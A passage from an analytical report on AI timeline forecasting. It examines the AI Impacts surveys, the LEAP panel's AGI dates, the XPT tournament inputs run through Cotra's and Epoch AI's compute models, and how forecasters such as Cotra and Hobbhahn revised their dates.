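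Some of the 17-year gap between the open survey and the researchers' answer about tasks must come from the definitions, since "every task" includes plumbing and surgery. Selection probably accounts for some of it too, because people who volunteer for a survey run by forecasters known for early dates are likely to find early dates plausible.

### From three answers to a curve

Nobody in the AI Impacts survey drew a probability curve. Each respondent gave three points, in one of two formats that the survey assigned at random. Half of them stated how many years it would take for the chance of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half stated the chance that it would happen within fixed periods. For machines able to do every task, these were the median answers in 2023:

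| Format | Early answer | Middle answer | Late answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% after 5 years | 50% after 20 years | 90% after 50 years |
| Fixed years | 10% within 10 years | 30% within 20 years | 50% within 40 years |

The median respondent gave a 50% chance after 20 years when asked in one format and after 40 years when asked in the other. Respondents were randomly assigned a format, so the format must have caused nearly all of the difference. After Grace and colleagues processed the answers, the two groups' 50% dates were 17 and 34 years away, in 2040 and 2057. Earlier rounds of the survey showed the same effect. Nobody knows which format gets more accurate answers, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally to get the published date of 2047.

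To combine the formats, the organisers need a probability for every year, including years that no question mentioned. They get it by fitting a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a family of curves for waiting times with two adjustable numbers. A curve with two adjustable numbers can usually pass through two points but not three, so the fitting procedure picks the one with the smallest total squared error:

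error = Σ (stated probability − fitted probability)²

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that fitting curves by minimising squared error misrepresents some respondents badly. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Squared error counts this as a miss of about ten percentage points, no worse than turning 50% into 60%, even though the curve's odds are 777 times the respondent's. Adamczewski tried an error measure that penalises such misses more heavily, and a more flexible curve that passes through all three of a respondent's points.

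Neither change made much difference to the pooled result, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable. Curve fitting matters if we want to know what a particular respondent believes, but it doesn't explain why survey dates are late.

### Pooling people who disagree

Once everyone has a curve, the organisers can average the probabilities for each year or average the dates for each probability. These sound like two routes to the same answer, but they can be decades apart. Take two invented forecasters, Ann and Ben:

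| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 |
| Ben | 2050 | 2105 | 2200 |
| Average of their dates | 2040 | 2070 | 2125 |
| Average of their probabilities | 2031 | 2050 | 2176 |

Ann's probability of arrival by 2050 is 90% and Ben's is 10%, so the average is 50% and the pooled median is 2050. Averaging their median dates instead gives 2070. Averaging probabilities also produces a much wider distribution, because it keeps Ann's early dates and Ben's late ones, whereas averaging dates produces a compromise that neither of them holds.

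With only two people, the median is the same as the average, so suppose Cal joins them and gives dates of 2035, 2045 and 2070. Cal is in the middle at every level, so the median forecast is Cal's. Now suppose Ben changes his 50% date from 2105 to 3005 and considers the event practically impossible before 2050. The average of the three 50% dates jumps from 2062 to 2362. The average probability for 2050 falls only from 53% to 49%, and the median doesn't change.

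Real respondents give answers like Ben's. In the 2023 survey, the mean number of years until a 90% chance of machines doing every task was about 457,000, while the median was 50, so averaging dates is useless for this survey. Grace and colleagues average the probabilities instead. Adamczewski prefers the median, which gives the same curve whether one takes it across dates or probabilities.

Averaging probabilities has its own weakness, because it hardly registers the difference between unlikely and extremely unlikely. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the average is 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1%, the average is still about 5%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead (multiplying the n odds together and taking the nth root) gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Adamczewski could not use this method on the survey because many of the curves reach 0% or 100%,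 and a single 0% makes the pooled probability zero.

#### How much the choices matter

Adamczewski's preferred analysis takes the median, uses the flexible curves and treats tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question, with equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
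| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's table has 2110 for occupations where the survey paper has 2116.)

The shift in the median from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from adding the answers about occupations. When Adamczewski analysed the two questions separately, the new method gave very similar median years to the old one. The pooling method matters more for the early and late dates. The combined forecast reaches 80% seven years before the original tasks forecast, even though half its weight comes from people who gave far later dates. Taking the median removes most of the influence of respondents who think the event is centuries away. It also removes most of the influence of those who think it is very close, which is why the 20% date moves from 2031 to 2048.

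The early part of the distribution often matters most when comparing expert judgements with compute-based forecasts. The choice between mean and median has important effects there, and there is no settled answer on which to use. Adamczewski chose the median mainly for convenience and had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

The pooled curve also doesn't show how little the respondents agree. A quarter of them gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. They didn't seem to expect this much disagreement. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task, only 10% said "a lot".

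### Every task or every occupation

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for automating all occupations was more than 60 years later than the median for all tasks, even though occupations are made up of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median answers were 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of automating all occupations.

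Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for automating occupations than for automating tasks, but they list several possible reasons. Only people asked about tasks were instructed to assume that science continues without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, which may have made full automation seem further away. Some may also have pictured only physical work when they read "occupation", or estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although both groups were instructed to consider only feasibility.

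When the same respondents named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, their answers fell most often into computer and mathematical occupations, ahead of science, healthcare and management. The order is nearly reversed in the AI Futures Model, where AI takes over coding first and this then speeds up everything else. A researcher who thought in 2023 that programming would be one of the last jobs to be automated had little reason to expect such a feedback loop to start early.

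Articles that report a date from the survey usually give only the earlier one, which is for tasks. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 results and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the date for occupations. The organisers had earlier done something similar in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, where they gave the date for tasks as the headline and remarked that leaving out the occupations data made it biased.

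Adamczewski's combined figure of 2073 avoids that selective reporting, but if people read the questions differently, it blends dates for two different events. It seems safer to use the two separate dates as a measure of how unstable the answers are. They are 69 years apart, which is three times the gap between the expert panel's AGI date and the AI Futures Project's date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, and both came from one population of researchers in the same month.

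### Removing the condition from LEAP's answer

The AGI dates that the Forecasting Research Institute published in spring 2026 assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying each probability by 80% removes the assumption:

| By | If AGI comes before 2100 | Without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
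| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The probability reaches 50% about halfway between 2050 and 2065, which gives the unconditional median of roughly 2057. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their unconditional probability by that year is 40%.

The size of the correction depends on the 80% figure. Someone who gave the same dates but a 95% chance of AGI this century would have an unconditional median of about 2052. With a 70% chance, it would be around 2063, and below 50% there would be no median this century.

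Without the condition, the panel's forecast is surprisingly close to that of Cotra's 2020 model, which gave 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The events differ, because Cotra's figures are for when somebody could afford to train a transformative system, while LEAP's are for when AGI is on the market. Still, the 2026 experts' timelines are not especially late compared with compute-based forecasts in general, only with those from newer models, which use faster growth rates and data on what AI can already do.

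#### Why medians don't always multiply

The table treats the panel as one person who holds all the median opinions, and no such person need exist. Suppose three panelists answer like this:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist 1 | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| Panelist 2 | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Panelist 3 | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 28.5% |

Multiplying the medians of the first two columns gives 40%, but the median panelist's probability of AGI by 2050 is 28.5%. In this example, the person who most doubts that AGI will arrive also expects it soonest if it does. Someone could reasonably hold both views if they think present methods will either succeed within a few decades or fail altogether. Other combinations of views could make the true figure higher than 40%. The organisers can avoid this error by multiplying each panelist's answers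 before taking the median. Without the individual answers, the 2057 estimate has an unknown error of perhaps several years.

Medians cause a related problem when a question has several mutually exclusive answers, because the median probabilities may not add up to 100%. For the ten-level scale of AI's impact, the institute reports averages, which always add up to 100%, so the experts' 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10 can be added to give a 35% chance of one or the other.

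### Forecasting what the panel will say

LEAP's question was also unusual in asking about agreement among the panelists rather than about AGI itself. This gives the question a clear answer without requiring the organisers to test an AI in every occupation. It probably also makes the dates somewhat later, because a cautious panelist might want evidence from many occupations before agreeing that a system qualifies. For dates late in the century, panelists also have to predict the opinions of a panel made up mostly of different people.

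An earlier LEAP question used the same method less successfully. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The average answer for that scenario was 23% of panelists, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

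*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, explains why a share of votes is not a probability. One panelist might think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everybody will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Another might be certain that exactly 23% will choose it. Both expect an average vote of 23%, so the published average can't distinguish between them, even though the first gives "rapid" a 23% chance of winning a majority and the second gives it none.

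Critics also objected to the lack of an option for less progress than the slow scenario, in which AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes. A commenter on titotal's post compared this with Metaculus, whose users tend to expect fast progress and whose median date for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032. The comparison is loose, since the Metaculus question sets many extra requirements. But a panelist who expected very little progress still had to predict votes for "slow", so a high number for that scenario doesn't mean that the progress it describes is likely.

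One of the report's authors replied that "best match" was meant to include outcomes beyond either end of the range. The author also defended asking about other panelists' answers, saying this lets the organisers reward accuracy on a question that would otherwise be hard to score. The institute had nevertheless corrected the report by December 2025, and it now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question doesn't have this fault, because it asked directly for the probability that a majority would agree.

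### What the forecasters assume about the world

Some compute-based forecasts, including the November dates from Lifland and colleagues, assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. AI Impacts' question about tasks is fairly close to this assumption, since respondents were to assume no major disruption to science and judge only what would be feasible. LEAP's question has no such condition, so its panelists had to allow for slowdowns of every kind.

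A simple calculation gives an idea of how much the assumption about slowdowns is worth. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, without one, the chance of AGI would be 20% by 2030 and would rise by two percentage points a year, reaching 50% in 2045. The forecaster also sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that delays everything by ten years. The probability by year t is then:

0.7 × (chance by t) + 0.3 × (chance by t − 10)

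The probability of AGI then reaches 50% in 2048, only three years later. If the slowdown instead prevented AGI for the rest of the century, the median would move to about 2056. So a forecaster who expects delays of ordinary length can't use them to explain a two-decade gap. Explaining it would require a high probability of a very long halt, or a different view of the technology.

Some evidence suggests that views of the technology do differ. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much AI progress would have been lost over the previous decade if only half as much of each of five inputs had been available. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced progress the most, but they considered all five inputs important. Grace and colleagues took the fairly even answers as evidence against the common view that cheap computation is the dominant driver of progress.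 An unusually large number of people answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some had misunderstood the question.

Researchers were also divided on whether AI would accelerate its own development. The 2023 survey included an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Of 299 respondents, 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about even odds and 47% thought it unlikely. In 2016 the figures were 29%, 21% and 50%. Between the two surveys, the median forecast for when machines could do every task moved from 2061 to 2047, but researchers did not become noticeably more convinced by the argument.

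The survey gave different questions to different random groups, so we can't tell from these answers whether the people who doubted the feedback argument also gave late dates. A more direct way to find out why someone gave a late date is to ask them to forecast spending, hardware prices and the other inputs to a compute model, as the organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament did.

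## Putting forecasters' own inputs into a compute model

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. They forecast AI milestones and several quantities that compute-based models use as inputs. Rose Hadshar, who worked with the institute, put the forecasts of those inputs into two such models. If the models then produced the forecasters' own dates, different inputs would explain the whole gap between compute-based and expert-judgement forecasts.

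Participants made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons, and the institute gave prizes for good ones. Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 within a few months, so for distant dates the institute rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that specialists were more worried than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of argument moved neither side much. Replacing a model's inputs with forecasters' own is another way to find the source of a disagreement, and it works even if nobody changes their mind.

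### From answers to inputs

Three questions were close enough to the inputs of Cotra's model to use in it. The organisers asked for the lowest price of a fixed amount of computing power and for the amount spent on compute in the largest AI experiment, both at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. They also asked how much more efficient training image classifiers would be by 2024 and 2030 than it was for AlexNet, a 2012 network. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question.

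The model needs growth rates, so Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, derived them from pairs of answers:

doubling time = years between the two dates × log 2 ÷ log(later value ÷ earlier value)

The median forecasts for spending were $35 million in 2024 and about $300 million in 2050. That is a factor of 8.6 over 26 years, or one doubling every 8.4 years.

A single growth rate doesn't capture the slowdown the forecasters expected. Their median for 2030 was about $100 million, which implies that spending doubles every four years until then and every 12 or 13 years afterwards. Hadshar's version therefore has too little spending around 2030. It probably also has too much after 2050, because it continues the average rate to the end of the century.

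The table sets the superforecasters' inputs beside Cotra's from 2020.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Superforecasters' range |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | 7 × 10^17 | 3.6 × 10^17 to 1.5 × 10^18 |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 to 7.5 years |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million | $10 million to $70 million |
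| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 to 11.2 years |
| Halving time of the compute needed for a given result | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 to 3.4 years |

Everything else stayed as Cotra had it, including the six anchors, their weights and the ceilings on growth.

### The result in Cotra's model

| Chance that the compute is affordable | Cotra's inputs | Superforecasters' median | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
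|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| By 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
| Median date | About 2050 | About 2090 | About 2065 | After 2100 |

With the superforecasters' inputs, the median moves from about 2050 to about 2090. Another of Hadshar's posts gives about 2080, but 2090 fits better because the model gives 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, and a straight line between these reaches 50% in 2088. Hadshar treats the last two columns as a 90% interval, but the range they span is probably wider than that because each column sets all three quantities to an extreme at once.

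Experts' forecasts were closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were, but the two groups' median inputs gave similar results. The experts' most aggressive inputs gave a 51% probability of transformative AI by 2050, the only case in which the tournament's numbers produced a higher probability than Cotra's. At most 21 experts answered any one of these questions, and only five or six of them specialised in AI.

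#### Why spending matters most

Hadshar found that spending growth was the largest cause of the difference. With Cotra's inputs, the cost of the largest training run rises from $1 billion to about $1 trillion by 2050, although the model's ceiling of 1% of GDP would limit it to perhaps half of that. With the superforecasters' inputs, it rises from $35 million to $275 million. Their 2050 figure for spending is therefore more than three orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's, while their figure for FLOP per dollar is about one order of magnitude lower.

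The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but this offsets little of the delay from their other inputs because the model limits how far algorithms can improve. For the medium-horizon anchor, the limit is a factor of 1,000. If the compute needed halves every 1.6 years, progress reaches that limit in 16 years and then stops. Hadshar also tried a slower halving time of 2.7 years, because image classification is an easier target than general ability, but the results barely changed.

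Together, the superforecasters' inputs give roughly four orders of magnitude less effective compute in 2050 than Cotra's. The figures in the dispute about Moore's law imply that each order of magnitude changes the probability by five or six percentage points. A reduction of four orders of magnitude would then lower the probability by 20 to 24 points, close to the actual drop of 26.

#### Two ways to forecast a budget

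Cotra worked backwards from what companies could afford. The largest technology companies had $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and could borrow against market values of nearly $1 trillion. She thought one of them could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project by 2040, including about $100 billion for the final training run. To reach that level from $1 billion in 2025, spending on the final training run would have to double about every two years. She expected slower growth later.

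Many of the superforecasters multiplied current training costs by a modest factor. Their teams wrote that these costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets and that developers were running out of text to train language models on. One team suggested that recent spending had been researchers showing off. Others expected competition between rich companies, or a national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, to push spending much higher.

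The two spending estimates partly answer different questions. Cotra asked what a company would pay if it had a real prospect of training a transformative model, while the superforecasters were asked what would be spent, whether or not anybody had such a prospect. Someone who thinks transformative AI is far off has good reason to expect smaller budgets. The spending forecast therefore partly reflects the forecaster's view on timelines, and treating it as a separate input to the model hides that.

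The forecasts of chip prices also contain mistakes. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many participants had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article and predicted future prices worse than those already available. The organisers had also asked about retail prices, although large buyers pay a half or a third as much. Some of the difference in this input therefore comes from these problems rather than from disagreement about the future of hardware.

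### The result in the Direct Approach model

*XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) repeated the exercise with Epoch AI's model, which takes its training requirement from scaling laws instead of biology. Hadshar replaced the inputs for spending and algorithms with XPT forecasts. The question about chip prices did not match any setting in the model, so hardware stayed at Epoch AI's default.

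| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run at the start | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Median date of TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| TAI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| TAI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
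| TAI by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

The model draws random samples, so the dates and probabilities are averages of five runs. Growth in spending again made the most difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress, while the starting budget hardly mattered. The superforecasters' ranges for both growth rates lie entirely below Epoch AI's. So does the experts' range for spending growth, but the top of their range for algorithmic progress slightly overlaps Epoch AI's.

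The forecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra assumed, but slower progress than Epoch AI's defaults. Epoch AI relied on an analysis from December 2022, two months after the tournament closed, which found much faster progress in computer vision than Cotra had assumed. Some of the gap between the forecasters and Epoch AI therefore exists because Epoch AI had newer data. Epoch AI also described its defaults as extrapolations of past trends, not as its staff's all-things-considered views.

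Using the superforecasters' inputs delays the median by 29 years in the Direct Approach, to 2065, and by about 40 years in Cotra's model, to 2090. The choice of model matters nearly as much, though part of the 25-year gap between the two results comes from leaving hardware at the default in one of the models.

### What the same forecasters said outright

After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute asked participants directly about timelines for TAI, defined here as a year of world economic growth above 15%. The median superforecaster gave this a 3.75% chance by 2070. With superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gave 35% and the Direct Approach gave 53%. The median expert gave 16%, compared with 65% from the Direct Approach with experts' inputs.

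Most of the disagreement therefore remains after the inputs have been aligned. To estimate how much, it helps to convert the probabilities into log-odds, because a fall from 4% to 2% is a bigger change of mind than a fall from 54% to 52%:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

| Forecast of TAI by 2070 | Probability | Log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach, Epoch AI's inputs | 76% | 1.15 | – |
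| Direct Approach, superforecasters' inputs | 53% | 0.12 | −1.03 |
| Superforecasters, asked directly | 3.75% | −3.25 | −3.37 |

Inputs account for 1.03 of the total distance of 4.40, or a little under a quarter. The same calculation gives 19% for the experts. For Cotra's model, using the figures for 2100 (78%, 60% and 3%), it gives 18%.

Hadshar published the probabilities but did not split the gap. The split is this report's own calculation, and the result depends on changing the inputs first and everything else afterwards. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give the Direct Approach a weight of 5% and otherwise put the chance of TAI by 2070 at about 1.2%. This person's overall probability would be 3.75% with the superforecasters' inputs and 4.9% with Epoch AI's. If we account for the forecaster's distrust of the model first, the probability falls from 76% to 4.9%, and changing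 the inputs then lowers it to 3.75%. In that order, the inputs explain only 6% of the gap, even though the start and end points are the same.

The order matters because changing the inputs makes little difference to the forecast of someone who doesn't trust the model. Nobody asked the superforecasters how they would forecast TAI if they accepted Epoch AI's growth rates, so the data can't show which order describes them better.

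### Whether the rest is about AI

Part of the remaining gap comes from the definition, because a forecaster could agree with the models about compute and still doubt that anything would make the world economy grow by 15% in a year.

Superforecasters in the survey also gave a 13% probability of AGI by 2070, more than three times their 3.75% for TAI. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation brought about by AI. The difference between the two forecasts is 1.34 in log-odds, or 31% of the whole gap. Inputs then explain 23% of the gap, doubts about the economic effect explain about 31%, and the remaining 46% is the difference between the model's 53% and the forecasters' 13% for AGI.

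Later work makes the economic part of this more plausible. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI specialists and superforecasters to assume that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Even then, the experts expected the US economy to grow only about 4% a year. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the economy came mainly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less from disagreement about how fast AI would improve.

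The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study, lists the economists' reasons. New technologies have often taken decades to raise productivity, power plants and data centres are slow to build, and no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Under rapid progress, the economists' typical 80% interval for growth in 2050 was 1% to 7%, and even the top of that interval is less than half of 15%. The study covers average growth in the United States, whereas the tournament's definition requires only one year of exceptional world growth. It still suggests many forecasters would give 15% growth a low probability however capable they expected AI to become.

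#### Answers that contradict each other

The superforecasters' direct answers are also hard to take at face value. They gave a 3.75% chance of 15% growth by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, although any such growth by 2070 would also count by 2100. The experts likewise gave 16% by 2070 but 10% by 2100. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least even odds of arriving by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, which meant by 2072.

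*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) contains a larger contradiction. During the tournament, superforecasters forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Their median probabilities were 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. Cotra's model with their inputs gives 3%, 20% and 60% for the same years. On this question, the superforecasters' direct forecast is about the same as the model's output for 2050 and higher for 2100.

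A straight line between the answers for 2050 and 2100 gives 42% by 2070, compared with 13% in the survey. The choice of question changes the split completely:

| Direct answer used for 2070 | Probability | Share of the gap due to inputs |
|---|---|---|
| World growth above 15% in a year | 3.75% | 23% |
| AGI, in the survey | 13% | 34% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI, interpolated | 42% | 70% |

The groups of respondents differed, which may explain some of this. About 30 superforecasters answered the question about Bostrom, while 78 answered the survey. The Bostrom question also came with team discussion and rewards, unlike the survey, and some people may have expected Bostrom to declare AGI early. Superforecasters gave a different median date, 2060, for a system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn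 a classic video game.

I put more weight on the tournament answers than on the survey answers because people spent longer on them. But neither set is consistent enough to show that superforecasters had a settled view that the models failed to capture. The 3.75% figure is best read as a forecast about economic growth.

### The training requirement as the crux

Nobody asked the tournament's participants how much compute transformative AI would need, and both of Hadshar's exercises left the modellers' assumption about this requirement unchanged.

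Daniel Kokotajlo objected that this leaves out the compute requirement, which he considered the most important and most subjective input. When he kept the rest of Cotra's model but used a distribution for the requirement that he found reasonable, the median was around 2030. A more extreme distribution than Cotra's could push the date arbitrarily far into the future. He thought the study was a nice exercise, but only practice for the real work of thinking about the requirement.

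Hadshar agreed that the requirement is more subjective than the other inputs and matters more, but replied that those inputs are negligible only for people who share Kokotajlo's view of the requirement. For someone who shares Cotra's view, they move the median from about 2050 to about 2090.

A simplified calculation shows how both can be right. It uses the two sets of inputs from the first table and puts a 1,000-fold ceiling on algorithmic gains in each. For Cotra's set, it assumes that better algorithms halve the compute needed every three years. It ignores the other ceilings.

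| Training requirement | Year with Cotra's inputs | Year with superforecasters' inputs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^29 FLOP | 2032 | 2037 | 5 years |
| 10^32 FLOP | 2041 | 2058 | 17 years |
| 10^35 FLOP | 2050 | 2086 | 36 years |

The two sets of inputs give dates only five years apart when the compute requirement is low, since algorithmic progress covers much of the distance before it reaches its limit. The gap is wider when the requirement is high, because the effect of slow growth in spending and chip performance accumulates over decades. Even five years matters to someone whose median is 2030, and another commenter told Kokotajlo that the superforecasters' numbers would noticeably lengthen his own timelines.

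That commenter also thought the forecasters would have predicted higher spending if they had agreed with Kokotajlo about the requirement. This seems right to me, and it weakens the whole method, since one person's spending forecast may not fit another person's estimate of the requirement.

Kokotajlo was also baffled by how low the spending forecasts were. He first read the most aggressive of them as implying a $140 million training run in 2032, then corrected himself because that number came from Hadshar's interpolation. The forecasters' own upper figure for 2030 was $250 million, which he still thought was too low. Someone pointed out in reply that the forecasts predated ChatGPT and Microsoft's largest investment in OpenAI.

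### Other people's inputs in the same model

Hadshar also estimated the inputs herself, based on the arguments from both sides and on data that came out after the tournament. By then Epoch AI had estimated that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022, already more than the superforecasters' median for 2024. She therefore gave their spending forecasts little weight and chose $650 million for 2025, doubling every three years. She used the superforecasters' shortest halving time for chip prices. She thought they would be closer to the truth than Cotra on algorithms, and chose halving times of 1.3 to 2.3 years.

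With these inputs, Cotra's model gives 53% by 2050, slightly more than with Cotra's own inputs. Hadshar did not adopt 53% as her forecast because she had not formed a view of the training requirement and was wary of a model so sensitive to its assumptions. She also noted that her work for the institute could have biased her.

Marius Hobbhahn did revise the requirement. Cotra had assumed that a transformative model would do about ten times as much computation per second as the brain. Hobbhahn's best guess was about a third of the brain's rate. He reasoned that people learn inefficiently, because they see little data and can't learn in parallel, and may need larger brains to compensate. Under Cotra's formula, a model that does less computation also has fewer parameters to train, so lowering the rate by 1.5 orders of magnitude lowers the requirement for the brain-sized anchors by about 2.7 orders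 of magnitude. At the growth rate of Cotra's inputs, the requirement would be met eight years earlier.

He cut the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3%, because modern training is far more efficient than natural selection. The genome anchor's weight fell from 10% to 1%, because he saw no good reason to equate bytes of DNA with parameters. He redistributed this weight among the other anchors. He also assumed slightly slower hardware progress, which was his only change that delayed the forecast date.

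| | Cotra | Hobbhahn's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Computation compared with the brain | 10 times | 0.3 times |
| Halving time of the compute needed for a given result | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 10% chance by | 2032 | 2025 |
| 50% chance by | 2052 | 2036 |
| 75% chance by | 2085 | 2052 |

These dates mark when the compute becomes affordable, and Hobbhahn allowed up to four more years for someone to build the system and for it to affect the economy. He thought the model's forecast was too narrow because it treats growth rates as fixed numbers, so his own forecast at the time was wider, with a median of 2041.

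Cotra's model gives a median of 2036 with Hobbhahn's inputs and about 2090 with the superforecasters'. The two nearly agree on algorithms, with a halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years for Hobbhahn and 1.6 years for the superforecasters. They also differ on hardware, but most of the 54-year gap comes from the training requirement, which the superforecasters did not estimate, and from spending, where Hobbhahn kept Cotra's figures.

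## How individual forecasters revised their dates

Cotra changed her model's assumptions two years after she built it, and Hobbhahn and Hadshar later changed them too. A revision is easier to explain than a disagreement between two people, because most of a forecaster's background views stay the same from one forecast to the next. Revisions and disagreements have much the same possible reasons: inputs, the training requirement, the definition, feedback and trust in the model. Some of these involve learning something about AI, while others only change what is being forecast.

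### Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040

In 2022, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. The 2020 column below gives her model's output, which was close to her own view at the time.

| Transformative AI by | 2020 | 2022 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 15% | 2.0 |
| 2036 | 15% | 35% | 3.1 |
| 2050 | 47% | 60% | 1.7 |

Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which tripled the odds from 0.18 to 0.54, as she reported. She took this to mean that everything she had seen and worked out since 2020 was three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Her arithmetic is right, but this interpretation requires both probabilities to be for the same event, and she had also lowered the bar for what counts as transformative.

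She listed her reasons for an earlier date roughly in order of importance. The last two rows are reasons for a later date, which she thought were much weaker overall.

| Reason | Part of the forecast that moved | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research would be enough | Definition, training requirement, feedback | Earlier |
| The first transformative models need not learn new skills quickly | Training requirement | Earlier |
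| A scaled-up language model gets an anchor of its own | Training requirement | Earlier |
| Investment and AI assistance speed up research | Feedback | Earlier |
| Deep learning kept improving with scale | Trust in the model | Earlier |
| Some benchmark scores rose faster than forecasters expected | Evidence from outside the model | Earlier |
| Computation in 2020 was nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed | Input | Earlier |
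| A model of a given size needs more training data | Training requirement | Later |
| Language models had few valuable commercial uses | Evidence from outside the model | Later |

In 2020, Cotra imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022, she thought automating most machine learning research would be enough, because the automated researchers could then build an AI scientist. If people would need ten years to build one, automated researchers that sped up the field tenfold would need one year.

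A model that only has to do AI research can also get by with shorter training horizons. The main reason for long horizons had been that a transformative model might need to pick up unfamiliar skills efficiently, and Cotra had seen little evidence that training this ability had come to take less compute. But a model that does AI research can learn from an enormous supply of existing code, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation that led to it.

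One commenter doubted that automating researchers would speed up progress so much. The benchmark gains that had impressed Cotra came mostly from fairly simple techniques run with huge amounts of compute, and replacing people with AI doesn't make computers run faster. Economists were still trying to settle this disagreement about experiment compute in 2026.

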